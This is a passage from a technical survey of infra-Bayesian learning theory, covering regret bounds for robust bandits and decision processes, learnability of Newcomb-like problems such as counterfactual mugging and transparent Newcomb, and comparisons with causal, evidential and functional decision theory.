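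They chose this modest target because the usual one can take too long to reach. In games against an adversary, the usual standard is the best fixed policy in hindsight, given what the opponent actually did. Tian and colleagues proved that a player who can't see the opponent's moves may need exponentially many episodes to meet that standard. In their example, the player has to enter a code of $H$ binary digits, which stays the same in every episode. The opponent scrambles the intermediate states at random, so the player learns nothing until the end of the episode, and then only whether the whole code was right. Any algorithm has a regret of order at least $\min\{\sqrt{2^HK},K\}$ after $K$ episodes. With 20 digits, this gives no useful guarantee before about a million episodes.

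Their algorithm has a regret of $\tilde O(K^{2/3})$ against the value of the game. It runs efficiently, and the bound doesn't depend on how many moves the opponent has, which matters because the environment may have infinitely many distributions to choose from. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, point out that neither the algorithm nor its guarantee adapts to how difficult the problem is.

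*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proved the first bound of order $\sqrt T$ for a large class of infra-Bayesian hypotheses, though in a setting without states. In each round the learner picks an option, or "arm", and sees an outcome. A hypothesis gives each arm a credal set of outcome distributions, and an adversary picks a distribution from the chosen arm's set. In one of the paper's examples, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. The residents of one district make a fixed average number of leisure trips, which the city doesn't know. They divide these trips unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, perhaps in response to the lights. A hypothesis specifies the average total and leaves the division open. The learner achieves nearly the best result that any timing could guarantee regardless of the division.

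The bound requires that the true hypothesis restrict the average outcome by linear equations, and that the coefficients of these equations depend linearly on the unknown parameters. The reward must be a convex function of the outcome and must not vary too steeply with it. The learner also has to see the outcome itself and not just the reward. Under these conditions, its regret over $N$ rounds is

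$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{R\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}}{S}\sqrt N + D_Z^2\,C\right).$$

Here $D_Z$ is the number of unknown parameters, $D_W$ the number of equations, $R$ a measure of the size of the parameters, and $C$ the range of the reward. $S$ is the sine of the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the edge of the set of possible outcomes. If they meet it at a very shallow angle, a small error in the parameters greatly changes which outcomes the hypothesis allows, so learning takes longer. Kosoy also proves a better bound, which grows only logarithmically with $N$, for cases where a suitable gap separates the hypotheses.

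*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) puts both settings into one theory. Its learner estimates the environment using a betting market where each hypothesis bets against the current odds. A true hypothesis makes money whenever the odds leave its credal set, and since total wealth is constant, this can't go on for long. With finitely many hypotheses, the accumulated error is at most $\ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)$ with probability $1-\delta$. This bound grows slowly with the number of hypotheses. For $\delta=0.01$, going from a thousand hypotheses to a million raises it from 12.2 to 19.1.

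Given the estimate, the learner chooses its decisions so that if a hypothesis implies they are poor, the data will probably count against that hypothesis. The *decision-estimation coefficient* measures how well this can work. It is roughly the largest regret a hypothesis can imply while its predictions stay within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the estimate. The distance is asymmetric, because a vague hypothesis is not penalized when the data fall inside its credal set, however precise the pattern they show.

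Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm's total regret grows no faster than $T^p$ for some $p<1$, which is stricter than requiring average regret to vanish in the limit. They proved that a class is learnable in this sense if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$ and the estimator's errors grow more slowly than $T$. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, the class is not learnable. The bounds on regret are loose. For a coefficient that shrinks like $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the upper bound is of order $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound is of order $T^{1/2}$.

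For decision processes with $S$ visible states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the theory gives a regret bound of $\tilde O(H\sqrt{S^3AT})$ over $T$ episodes. For large $T$, this is lower than the earlier bound of Tian and colleagues, $\tilde O(H^2(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3})$. One factor of $H$ in the earlier bound only reflects a different scaling of the rewards. Without that factor, and ignoring logarithms and constants, the new bound is lower once $T$ exceeds $S^7A$, which is 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions. The new algorithm is not computationally efficient, and nobody has found an efficient one with regret of order $\sqrt T$ for these processes.

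Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give a polynomial-time bandit algorithm with regret $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. It applies to linear hypotheses for which both the arms and the average outcomes fill a ball. Their first algorithm played each arm for a block of fixed length and had regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The AI model GPT-6 Astra improved the bound to $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$, and the resulting algorithm ends a block as soon as the average outcome differs too much from what the learner currently expects.

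Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm almost certainly doesn't exist. For example, replacing the ball of average outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes, makes finding the best arm hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

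| Bound | Hypotheses | Total regret | Efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | credal transitions between visible states | $\tilde O(T^{2/3})$ | yes |
| Kosoy | linear bandits | $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ | not studied |
| Appel and Kosoy | both of the above | $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ | no |
| Kosoy and Pathak | linear bandits on balls | $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ | yes |

### Counterfactual mugging and the existing bounds

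None of these bounds covers the supra-POMDP for counterfactual mugging. They assume that every credal set is a non-empty set of full probability distributions, but some transitions in $M_\nu$ end in a contradiction and lose probability. The results for decision processes also assume that the agent sees the state, but the state of $M_\nu$ includes a prediction that the agent never sees.

A model of counterfactual mugging must include the hidden prediction. If the model has only visible states, the environment may pay either $10,000 or nothing after tails. On the loss scale used before, getting nothing is a loss of 0.990 and losing $100 is a loss of 1.

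| Agent's policy | Loss after heads | Worst loss after tails | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | 1 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Refuse on heads | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

A worst-case planner with this model refuses to pay, because the environment can withhold the prize on tails whatever the agent would have done on heads. In $M_\nu$ the hidden prediction makes the prize on tails depend on what the agent would have done on heads, and a model with separately chosen transitions can't represent that dependence.

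There is a way around the difficulty, though it has a drawback. In Appel and Kosoy's general theory, a single decision can be a policy for a whole episode, and the outcome can be the complete record of that episode. Counterfactual mugging is then an ordinary bandit with two arms, paying and refusing, and doesn't require a supra-POMDP.

Standard bandit theory gives a rather good bound on regret. Kosoy quotes a result for the UCB algorithm, which tries the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. With two arms and rewards between −1 and 1, its regret over $N$ rounds is at most $32\ln N/g+6$, where $g$ is the difference between the arms' average rewards. In counterfactual mugging, $g$ is about 0.98 on this scale. Converted back to losses, the total regret over a million episodes is at most 229, which is what the agent would lose by refusing in about 470 of them. The learner that came to refuse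 in the same problem estimated the value of each action after heads, whereas UCB here estimates the value of each policy before the toss.

The argument does not use pseudocausality, but it does require the predictor to respond to the policy the learner has drawn for the episode, as the formal definition of a Newcombian problem assumes.

Bandit algorithms that treat each policy as a separate arm have to try every policy, and there can be far too many. For example, an agent with two actions that sees one of two observations at each of ten steps can face 1,023 different situations, which gives it $2^{1023}$ policies. A step-by-step model such as $M_\nu$ is much more compact, and it lets the agent use what it learns under one policy to judge others. So there is a regret rate for counterfactual mugging itself, but as yet only Gelb's limit for learning with the infra-Bayesian hypotheses designed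 for such problems.

### Late behaviour and lasting mistakes

Gelb's theorem divides time into episodes, so the predictor looks ahead only to the end of the current episode, and a mistake by the agent can spoil only the episode where it happens. A theorem about a single endless run has to assume each of these limits separately.

Kosoy and Appel's continuity condition deals with the first difficulty. It requires the influence of distant future behaviour on the present to fade. Without it, an agent may have no best policy. For example, a lender might make a loan today if and only if the borrower will repay it on some later day. The discounted loss from repaying on day $n$ is proportional to $\gamma^n$, so the borrower always does better by repaying later, but a borrower who never repays gets no loan.

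In other cases a best policy exists, but a learner can't find it by experimenting. When the predictor fills the box only if the agent will one-box for ever, an agent that knows the rule can always take one box, but a learner has to experiment. In ordinary problems it can limit the reward it loses by spacing out its experiments or delaying them. Here it loses the prize in every round if it experiments even once, including the rounds before the experiment.

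The second difficulty also arises in ordinary environments, and Ryabko and Hutter's theorem on attaining the best long-run reward shows how far one can relax the assumption of fresh starts. Their environments may respond in any way to the whole history of actions and observations. The main condition, *value-stability*, is that the agent can recover from mistakes without losing too much reward. After any history of length $k$, some policy must from then on keep up with the best possible rewards, apart from a one-time shortfall whose size grows more slowly than $k$. This policy may rely on full knowledge of the environment, and its probability of success must approach 1 quickly enough over longer stretches of time. The theorem covers any countable class of such environments.

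Two predictors that rely on the agent's past choices illustrate value-stability. The first fills the box if the agent took only one box in most of the last 100 episodes. After any history, about 50 episodes of one-boxing are enough to get the box filled again, so the reward lost during recovery is bounded and the condition holds. The second predictor goes by the majority of all episodes so far. An agent that has two-boxed in all $k$ episodes so far must one-box about $k$ times before the box is filled, so the lost reward grows in proportion to $k$ and the condition fails. Value-stability is a sufficient condition, so this failure doesn't prove that the second predictor is unlearnable. A learner that experiments rarely may never two-box often enough to need a long recovery.

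The theorem gives no rate, and it doesn't extend to predictors that respond to the agent's policy rather than its record. Neither of the two assumptions implies the other. The fork between left and right, where the first step determines all later losses, satisfies the continuity condition but allows no recovery.

### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 points in the opaque box and 1 point in the transparent one. Let $p$ be the agent's probability of one-boxing and $a$ the predictor's accuracy. The predictor expects one-boxing with probability $p(2a-1)+(1-a)$, which is $p$ for a perfect predictor and 1/2 for one that guesses. The agent's average reward is then

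$$10\,\big[p(2a-1)+(1-a)\big]+(1-p)=11-10a+(20a-11)\,p.$$

This rises with $p$ when $a$ is above 0.55 and falls when $a$ is below 0.55. In the simulations, the agent switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at exactly this accuracy and earned the best possible average both above and below it.

The agent did not learn any of this, because it had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. The paper acknowledges that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". The worst-case rule made no difference either, because each policy has only one expected reward when the accuracy is known. Any program that calculated the formula above for a range of values of $p$ and picked the value with the highest result would have behaved the same way. The test shows that the code compares policies correctly, but a test of learning would have to hide the payoffs or the accuracy from the agent.

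The agent did learn something in a second experiment, on a two-armed bandit. One arm gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, there are no other rewards or losses. In a risky world, pulling the better arm also carries a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent had a prior over which arm was better but left it entirely open whether the world was safe or risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that gave the risky world a definite probability. The table shows the results for Bayesian agents that always took the arm with the higher expected reward.

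| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median total regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In safe worlds, its median regret was 39.6 points, about a hundred times that of the Bayesian with the right prior. These figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the dangerous arm. If so, 39.6 points is what the agent would lose by taking the worse arm 99 times, at 0.4 points each time. The agent learned which arm gave a reward more often,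 then avoided that arm because it was the one that might be dangerous.

This regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as the paper acknowledges, whereas the theorems guarantee regret that grows more slowly. These results don't conflict, because the paper's regret is relative to the best policy for the true world, while the theorems' regret is relative to the best guarantee available under the agent's hypothesis. If the world may be risky, that guarantee is the 0.3 points a round from the worse arm, and the agent has almost no regret relative to it.

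An agent that had "the world is safe" as a separate hypothesis, with its own weight in the prior, would have to do better in safe worlds in the long run. The game goes on unchanged after a catastrophe, so the dangerous arm is not a trap in the learning-theory sense. The agent could tell safe worlds from risky ones fairly reliably by pulling that arm until the first catastrophe, or 300 times if none occurred. In a risky world, it would lose about 900 points on average during this test. A game of 100 rounds is too short for the full test, but over a million rounds in a safe world the agent would gain nearly 400,000 points.

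## Is a problem that fails the condition impossible to learn?

Gelb's theorem covers only pseudocausal problems. On other problems, an agent that plans with the supra-POMDP $M_\nu$ can fail, as it does in full-box-dependent transparent Newcomb. Another kind of learner might still succeed, but Kosoy doubts it. In her exchange with Chris Leong about the Nirvana device, she argued that we shouldn't expect agents to succeed in such problems, because success would conflict with learning.

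### The falsification argument

Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. A learner that observes something one of its hypotheses rules out must drop that hypothesis and act on the others.
2. In a problem that isn't pseudocausal, the best policy may prescribe an action for a situation that never arises if the agent's hypothesis is correct. The payoff depends on whether the agent would really take that action.
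3. If the situation did arise, the learner would drop the hypothesis, and with it the only reason for the action. A predictor that foresees this treats the agent as one that would not take the action.

So one can't rely on a learner to play optimally in such a problem.

A simplified version of one of Kosoy's examples fits these steps. The agent sees a light, which is always red, and then plays Newcomb's problem with an opaque box. The predictor fills the box if and only if the agent would take one box after seeing a *green* light. The best policy is to take one box on green and both on red, which earns $1,001,000 every time. But an agent that saw a green light would know it had misunderstood the game. It would have no reason to give up $1,000 because of a rule it no longer believed, so it would take both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, even though the light is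 red.

Leong replied that he expected learning agents to learn to solve such problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy answered that an impossibility theorem probably exists, but she didn't state one, and nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation since. She also made an exception for infra-Bayesian physicalism, a related theory whose hypotheses describe the universe from outside the agent. She thinks an agent using it would take one box in the repeated full-box-dependent version, though it might take both in the game with the light.

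The argument fits full-box-dependent transparent Newcomb less well, because an agent with an optimal policy never sees anything that contradicts its hypothesis. An agent that would take both boxes if it saw a full one never sees a full box, so it never learns what taking only that box would earn. This explains how a learner can get stuck with the worse disposition, but it doesn't show that a learner can't learn the better one.

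The argument also rules out a problem that can be learned. In the empty-box-dependent version, the best policy takes one box on seeing an empty one, but an agent with that policy never sees an empty box. All three steps of the argument apply, and the problem fails Condition P. Yet $M_\nu$ ranks the policies correctly, and Gelb's theorem applies. The argument fails here because $M_\nu$ allows for wrong predictions, so seeing an empty box doesn't contradict it. Only taking one box at that point does. An observation that the rules of the game exclude need not contradict the learner's hypothesis, which is looser than those rules.

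### Four policies as four options

Full-box-dependent transparent Newcomb fails all versions of the condition, so it is a better test of Kosoy's claim. The calculation here is new. Suppose the learner picks one of the four policies before each episode and follows it throughout. The predictor is perfect and reads the policy picked for that episode. As before, $1,000,000 has a loss of 0, $1,000 a loss of 0.999 and nothing a loss of 1.

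| Policy for the episode | The agent sees | Winnings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | full box | $1,000,000 | 0 |
| One if empty, both if full | empty box | $0 | 1 |
| Both if empty, one if full | full box | $1,000,000 | 0 |
| Always both boxes | empty box | $1,000 | 0.999 |

A learner that tries each policy once has a total loss of 1.999. If it then repeats a policy that won the million, its mean loss over 1,000 episodes is about 0.002 and keeps falling with more episodes. However, a learner with low regret on $M_\nu$ may have a loss of 0.999 in nearly every episode.

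The same procedure works for the stricter predictor, which fills the box only if the agent would take one box whatever it saw. The four policies then have losses of 0, 1, 0.999 and 0.999, and the learner settles on always taking one box. The procedure also works in the game with the light, where the learner finds out, without ever seeing a green light, that the policy "one box on green, both on red" pays $1,001,000. The learner keeps to the policy it picked and records the winnings, so it never has to decide whether to trust a hypothesis that an observation has contradicted.

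If the payoffs are random, trying each policy once isn't enough, but a bandit algorithm such as UCB can estimate each policy's average payoff. With a fixed number of steps, actions and observations, there are finitely many policies, and each has a fixed expected loss in any given Newcombian problem. The class of all such problems is therefore learnable, including those that fail every version of the condition. An impossibility theorem would have to assume a more restricted learner, a stronger predictor or limited time.

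A predictor that defeats this learner is easy to find. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) study repeated games against an opponent that responds to the learner's whole policy. They measure *policy regret*, which compares the learner's results with what the best fixed policy would have achieved, given how the opponent would have responded to it. They prove that if the opponent can remember all earlier policies, policy regret may grow in proportion to the number of episodes. Such an opponent can make the first episode a trap by punishing the learner for its first policy in every later episode.

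A predictor with a limited memory is much less of a problem. If it fills the box only when the agent would have taken just one box on seeing both full in each of the last ten episodes, the learner can keep each policy for ten episodes and ignore the first nine results. It then needs 40 episodes to test all four policies.

### Varying actions and varying dispositions

The learner in this calculation experiments with whole policies. Most reinforcement learners experiment with actions, and the difference matters here. Suppose an agent is unsure whether the predictor follows the full-box-dependent rule or the box is simply always empty. The two hypotheses predict the following:

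| Policy | If the box is always empty | If the predictor follows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always one box | empty, $0 | full, $1,000,000 |
| One if empty, both if full | empty, $0 | empty, $0 |
| Both if empty, one if full | empty, $1,000 | full, $1,000,000 |
| Always both boxes | empty, $1,000 | empty, $1,000 |

An agent that would take both boxes if it saw a full one can still vary what it does with an empty one. It could take one box a thousand times and both boxes a thousand times. But the hypotheses predict the same result in every episode, so an agent that thought them equally likely at the start will still think so after all 2,000. It can tell them apart only by changing what it *would* do if it saw a full box.

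This experiment costs little. For one episode, the agent resolves to take one box if it sees a full one, and to take both as usual if the box is empty. The agent gets its usual $1,000 if the box is always empty, and $1 million if the predictor follows the rule.

A learner that chooses its action only after seeing the box, and sometimes picks at random, runs this experiment if the predictor foresees its random choices. The predictor then fills the box in every episode in which the learner would happen to take one box on seeing it full. Each random choice therefore changes the learner's disposition for that episode, and the learner discovers the million. It never finds out what taking both boxes would pay when the box is full, because the predictor leaves the box empty whenever the learner would do that. The learner goes on taking one box unless it started with a very high estimate of that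 payoff.

If the predictor instead goes by the agent's more likely action, random experiments don't help the agent learn. An agent that would take both boxes 95% of the time always finds the predictor's box empty, so it never gets to try taking only that box when it is full.

A predictor might also fill the box with probability $p$, where $p$ is the agent's probability of taking one box on seeing it full. The agent then sees some full boxes, but it learns the wrong lesson from them. If it takes both boxes whenever one is empty, its average winnings in dollars are

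$$1{,}000+1{,}000{,}000\,p-1{,}000\,p^2,$$

which rises all the way to $p=1$. But whenever the box is full, taking both pays $1,000 more. A learner that compares the two actions at that point comes to prefer taking both, and the box is soon almost always empty.

In the version with an opaque box, a learner that switched to two-boxing soon got bad results, which could lead it back to one-boxing. Here the bad results come when the box is empty, and the learner records them under a different observation, so its estimate for taking both boxes when both are full stays at $1,001,000, which is correct. This is an instance of Bell and colleagues' theorem, since taking only one box when both are full isn't ratifiable against this predictor.

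### Acausal hypotheses in the prior

A learner can also reason about dispositions directly if its hypotheses take the whole policy as input. Kosoy and Appel's 2020 definition of learnability covers such acausal hypotheses, as does Proposition 12, their result on priors for learnable classes.

For example, let a class contain the full-box-dependent rule and its reverse, under which the predictor fills the box if and only if the agent would take both boxes on seeing it full. An agent can try each of the four policies once and then repeat the best. The four trials add at most $1-\gamma^4$ to its discounted loss, which tends to zero as $\gamma$ tends to 1, so the class is learnable. By Proposition 12, an agent that plans with a prior over the two hypotheses learns it too. Under this definition, Kosoy's expected theorem can't be that an acausal hypothesis makes a class unlearnable.

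Such a planner may adopt the right disposition before it has any evidence. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.01 to the full-box-dependent rule, 0.5 to "the box is always empty" and 0.49 to "the box is always full". Let $1,001,000 have a loss of 0, $1,000,000 a loss of 0.001 and $1,000 a loss of 0.999. If the agent would take both boxes on seeing an empty one, its expected losses for one episode are:

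| On seeing a full box | Predictor follows the rule | Always empty | Always full | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.5000 |
| Take both | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.5095 |

The agent resolves to take one box, even though it gives the rule a probability of only 1%. It would do so whenever it thought the rule was more than about a thousandth as likely as "always full". If the box is full, the agent can rule out "always empty". To tell the other two hypotheses apart, it has to change its disposition for an episode and see whether the box is still full.

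This planner doesn't exactly follow the first step of Kosoy's argument. Suppose it sees green in the game with the light. This rules out the hypothesis that the light is always red, but under that hypothesis the agent's response to green still determines whether the box is full when the light is red. The infra-Bayesian update keeps track of losses in branches that didn't occur, so the hypothesis still counts in favour of taking one box. Kosoy thinks this makes the agent too updateless.

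The harm done by the failed hypothesis depends on how far ahead the predictor looks. If each prediction concerns only the current episode, the hypothesis loses its influence when the episode ends. The hypothesis rules out any record that contains a green light, so nothing the agent does after such a record can change its loss under that hypothesis, and the update at the end of the episode gives the hypothesis a weight of 0. Following it until then adds at most $1-\gamma$ to the discounted loss, which goes to 0 in the limit that defines learnability.

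The first step of the argument is therefore too strong for episodic problems. A learner must drop a hypothesis that has failed, but it can wait until the episode ends. The argument is more convincing for a single endless run, where the predictor's actions may depend on how the agent behaves long after the surprising observation, and there may be no point at which the agent can drop the hypothesis without losing much reward.

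### What trial and error misses

Kosoy anticipated the bandit solution and granted that an algorithm based on Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm, would converge if one didn't care how fast. But she thought this blind trial and error missed the point, because an agent should be able to exploit regularities in the world, in Newcomb-like problems as elsewhere.

One thing it misses is scale. Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that the number of policies can be a real barrier. Even if the opponent responds only to the current policy, and always in the same way, the learner's regret over $T$ episodes may be of order

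$$\min\{T,\,|\Pi|\},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies. Without some regularity in the opponent's responses, the result of one policy tells the learner nothing about the others. It doesn't help if the opponent reveals its strategy after each episode, because the learner still doesn't know how it would have responded to a different policy.

A simple example is a predictor that pays a million for one secret policy and nothing for any other. With two actions, two possible observations and three steps, the agent can face seven situations, so it has $2^7=128$ policies and needs 64.5 tries on average to find the right one. With ten steps, it has no realistic chance of finding the right policy.

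This difficulty doesn't depend on pseudocausality, though, and a pseudocausal problem can still be slow to learn. If fair coin tosses determine the observations in the secret-policy game, every situation has a positive probability under every policy. The game then satisfies Condition P, but the learner still has to guess.

Structure can still help an agent learn a problem that fails the condition. Suppose each episode of full-box-dependent transparent Newcomb begins with one of 20 signs, drawn at random, and the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box after that sign. The agent has $4^{20}$ policies, about 1.1 trillion, but a learner that knows the predictor treats the signs separately can solve 20 small problems instead. Testing four responses to each sign leads to a total loss of about 40. The game still fails Gelb's definition, because a wrong prediction after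 any one sign can keep the box empty, and the agent then can never refute it.

The general algorithms that avoid trying every policy rely on assumptions that rule out this kind of predictor. Nguyen-Tang and Arora require the opponent to be *consistent*: if two policies prescribe the same behaviour in some state at some step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there. Their learner then has regret of order $\sqrt T$, with a bound that depends on the logarithm of the number of policies. Newcomb's original problem meets the requirement because it has only one state, and the prediction concerns what the agent does there. The transparent versions don't, because the predictor fills the box before the agent has a decision to make, based on what the agent would do later. Counterfactual mugging doesn't either, because the prize on tails depends on behaviour after heads, so the assumption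 also excludes some pseudocausal problems.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the $\sqrt T$ rate to learners that see only part of the state. It replaces consistency with a smoothness condition, which requires that if the learner's expected behaviour at some step changes slightly, the opponent's response at that step also changes only slightly. The learner fits a model of the world and the opponent to all its data, keeps the policy that looks best under the most favourable plausible model, and replaces it when the data contradict that model.

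The proof also assumes that every possible record of an episode has at least some minimum probability under every model. This assumption fails for a perfect predictor that never shows a full box to an agent that would take both boxes. So for learners that exploit structure in this way, the theory again requires some chance of seeing the situation in question, as in the noisy version of the problem.

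### Which learners the limit binds

The limit applies to learners that compare actions only after seeing the box, unless the predictor foresees their random experiments. It also applies to learners whose hypotheses are all step-by-step models driven by actions, because Appel's theorem shows that no such model can represent the full-box-dependent rule with a perfect predictor.

A learner that chooses whole policies avoids the limit if the predictor responds to the policy chosen for the episode. Aryal and colleagues' agent comes close to this design. At every step it calculates the worst-case value of each policy on a finite list, picks the best, and passes both the policy and an action drawn from it to the environment. But the implementation handles only problems in which the agent sees nothing before it chooses, so it can't yet play the transparent versions. Nobody has built an infra-Bayesian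 agent that learns the full-box-dependent rule from experience, and no known general algorithm would learn it much faster than trying policies one at a time.

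## What the limits imply for one-boxing and updateless choice

In Gelb's comparison of decision theories, an infra-Bayesian agent can fail on only one problem, full-box-dependent transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory fail on several. Whether this failure counts against the infra-Bayesian agent depends on which problems one can fairly expect an agent to solve.

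### The theories compared

Every agent in this table knows the rules of its problem. The infra-Bayesian agent plans with $M_\nu$, the model that allows every prediction and drops the runs that refute a prediction. "Best" marks the choices with the lowest true expected loss.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box (best) | one box (best) |
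| XOR blackmail | refuse (best) | pay | refuse (best) |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | pay (best) |
| Empty-box-dependent transparent Newcomb | always both | undefined if empty | one if empty, both if full (best) |
| Full-box-dependent, noisy predictor | always both | always both | one if full (best over many episodes) |
| Full-box-dependent, perfect predictor | always both | undefined if full | one or both if full |

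Evidential decision theory has no answer in two of the rows because it rates an act by what is likely given that act. In the last row, a perfect predictor never shows a full box to an agent that would then take both. Taking both boxes after seeing a full one therefore has probability zero, so the agent cannot condition on it. If the predictor has a 1% error rate, the act is possible, and both the evidential and the causal agent take both boxes. They earn an average of $11,000 per episode, compared with $1,000,000 for the best policy.

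Gelb describes infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to *functional decision theory*, which gives the best answer in every row. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) ask an agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and to choose the output that would lead to the best outcome. Other theories instead consider which physical action would be best, as Levinstein and Soares (2020) explain in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The difference matters when something else computes the same function. Two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum even when they are far apart, and an accurate predictor is related to the agent in a similar way. So when the agent imagines deciding differently, it also imagines a different prediction.

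Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to a blackmailer with a program that sends the victim a letter demanding $1,000 and publishes a damaging secret if the victim doesn't pay. Publication would cost the victim $1,000,000. The blackmailer runs the program only if she predicts that the victim would pay. Causal and evidential agents pay when the letter comes. A functional decision theorist refuses even after receiving the letter, because agents that refuse rarely get such letters. If the blackmailer mistakenly threatens a refuser with probability $\varepsilon$, refusing costs \$1,000,000$\,\varepsilon$ on average and paying costs \$1,000. The functional decision theorist refuses if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.1% and pays if it is higher.

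An infra-Bayesian agent does the same. Suppose publication has a loss of 1, paying has a loss of 0.001, and hearing nothing has a loss of 0. If the blackmailer correctly expects a refusal, the refuser's expected loss is $\varepsilon$. If she wrongly expects payment, she sends the letter, but the refusal contradicts her prediction, so the loss is 0. The worst-case expected loss is therefore $\varepsilon$ for refusing and, by the same reasoning, 0.001 for paying.

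Functional decision theory, however, requires an account of what else would be different if the agent's decision function had a different output, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as given. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead start with many models of how outcomes depend on its behaviour and learn which to use. Gelb counts this as an advantage, since a learning agent can run the theory as code.

### Representing an updateless agent's problem

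An agent with a better hypothesis than $M_\nu$ would not fail in the last row of the table. In 2020 Kosoy and Appel proved a theorem they called Maximin UDT (updateless decision theory).

Let $S$ be a set of policy-dependent environments, and let $e^\pi$ be the distribution over histories that results when environment $e$ responds to policy $\pi$. Kosoy and Appel assume that their continuity condition on the distant future holds with the same bound for every environment in $S$. Any finite set meets this requirement if each of its members depends continuously on the policy. They then form the acausal hypothesis

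$$\Theta(\pi)=\text{the closed convex hull of }\{e^\pi : e\in S\}$$

and prove that

$$\arg\min_\pi\ \sup_{e\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{e^\pi}[L]\;=\;\arg\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\Theta(\pi)}[L].$$

The best policies for the hypothesis are therefore those with the lowest worst-case loss over the environments in $S$. This is because adding mixtures and limits to a set of distributions doesn't change its highest expected loss. The further steps needed to meet the theory's formal requirements at most shift and rescale every policy's losses in the same way, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

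If $S$ contains a single environment, the agent reproduces updateless choice exactly. In full-box-dependent transparent Newcomb, $\Theta$ assigns a full box to the two policies that take one box on seeing it full, and an empty box to the other two. The agent picks one of the first two policies and wins the million. Kosoy and Appel's proof of dynamic consistency covers acausal hypotheses, so the agent also keeps to its policy after seeing the box.

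When several environments are possible, the worst-case rule can give a different choice from the usual version of UDT, which averages over a prior. Suppose the mugger in a counterfactual mugging may be honest or may never pay out. The mugger asks for $100 on heads, and an honest one gives the agent $10,000 on tails if it would have paid. An updateless agent that thinks the mugger is honest with probability $q$ expects to gain $5{,}000q-50$ dollars from a policy of paying, so it pays whenever $q$ is above 1%. If a single infra-Bayesian hypothesis contains both muggers, the agent plans for the dishonest one and refuses. If the two muggers are separate hypotheses with weights $q$ and $1-q$, it makes the same choice as the updateless agent.

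Kosoy and Appel said analysing the problems this way is in a sense cheating, because it assumes the agent already has the right hypothesis. They were more interested in whether an agent with a broad prior could learn the problem by facing it repeatedly. Infra-Bayesian theory can therefore represent the whole range of updateless choice, and its limits concern learning.

### Which problems are fair

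Causal decision theorists have long argued that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and that an agent shouldn't be blamed for missing the prize. Yudkowsky agrees that some problems reward irrationality. Suppose a predictor puts a million dollars in a box only if it expects the agent to choose among the boxes by alphabetical order. An agent that compares consequences in the usual way misses the million, but this doesn't show that choosing alphabetically is rational.

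He argues that Newcomb's predictor is different because it ignores how the agent reaches its decision. Someone who takes one box out of superstition gets the same million as someone who does so after long reflection. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They know of no fair problem in which functional decision theory does worse than a rival theory.

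The formal definition of a Newcombian problem already includes much of this criterion, because $\nu$ depends on the agent's policy and not on the reasoning behind it. Without some such restriction, no decision theory comes out best. *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* contains the objection that adopting functional decision theory makes people worse off in the actual world, because academic philosophers will think them silly. It also quotes the reply that this is the kind of problem people call unfair.

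Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their criterion is hard to make precise. Suppose Fiona, a functional decision theorist, plays a game in which players lose if they do the same thing as a copy of her. The outcome depends only on the player's action, but Fiona always loses and others may win. It seems fairer to compare her results with those of a causal decision theorist playing against a copy of himself, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to turn this into a general rule.

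Repeating the problem removes part of this difficulty. If the copy is a snapshot of Fiona from before the first round and remembers none of the rounds, it does the same thing every time, and Fiona can learn to do something else. She loses in every round only if the copy also has all her memories.

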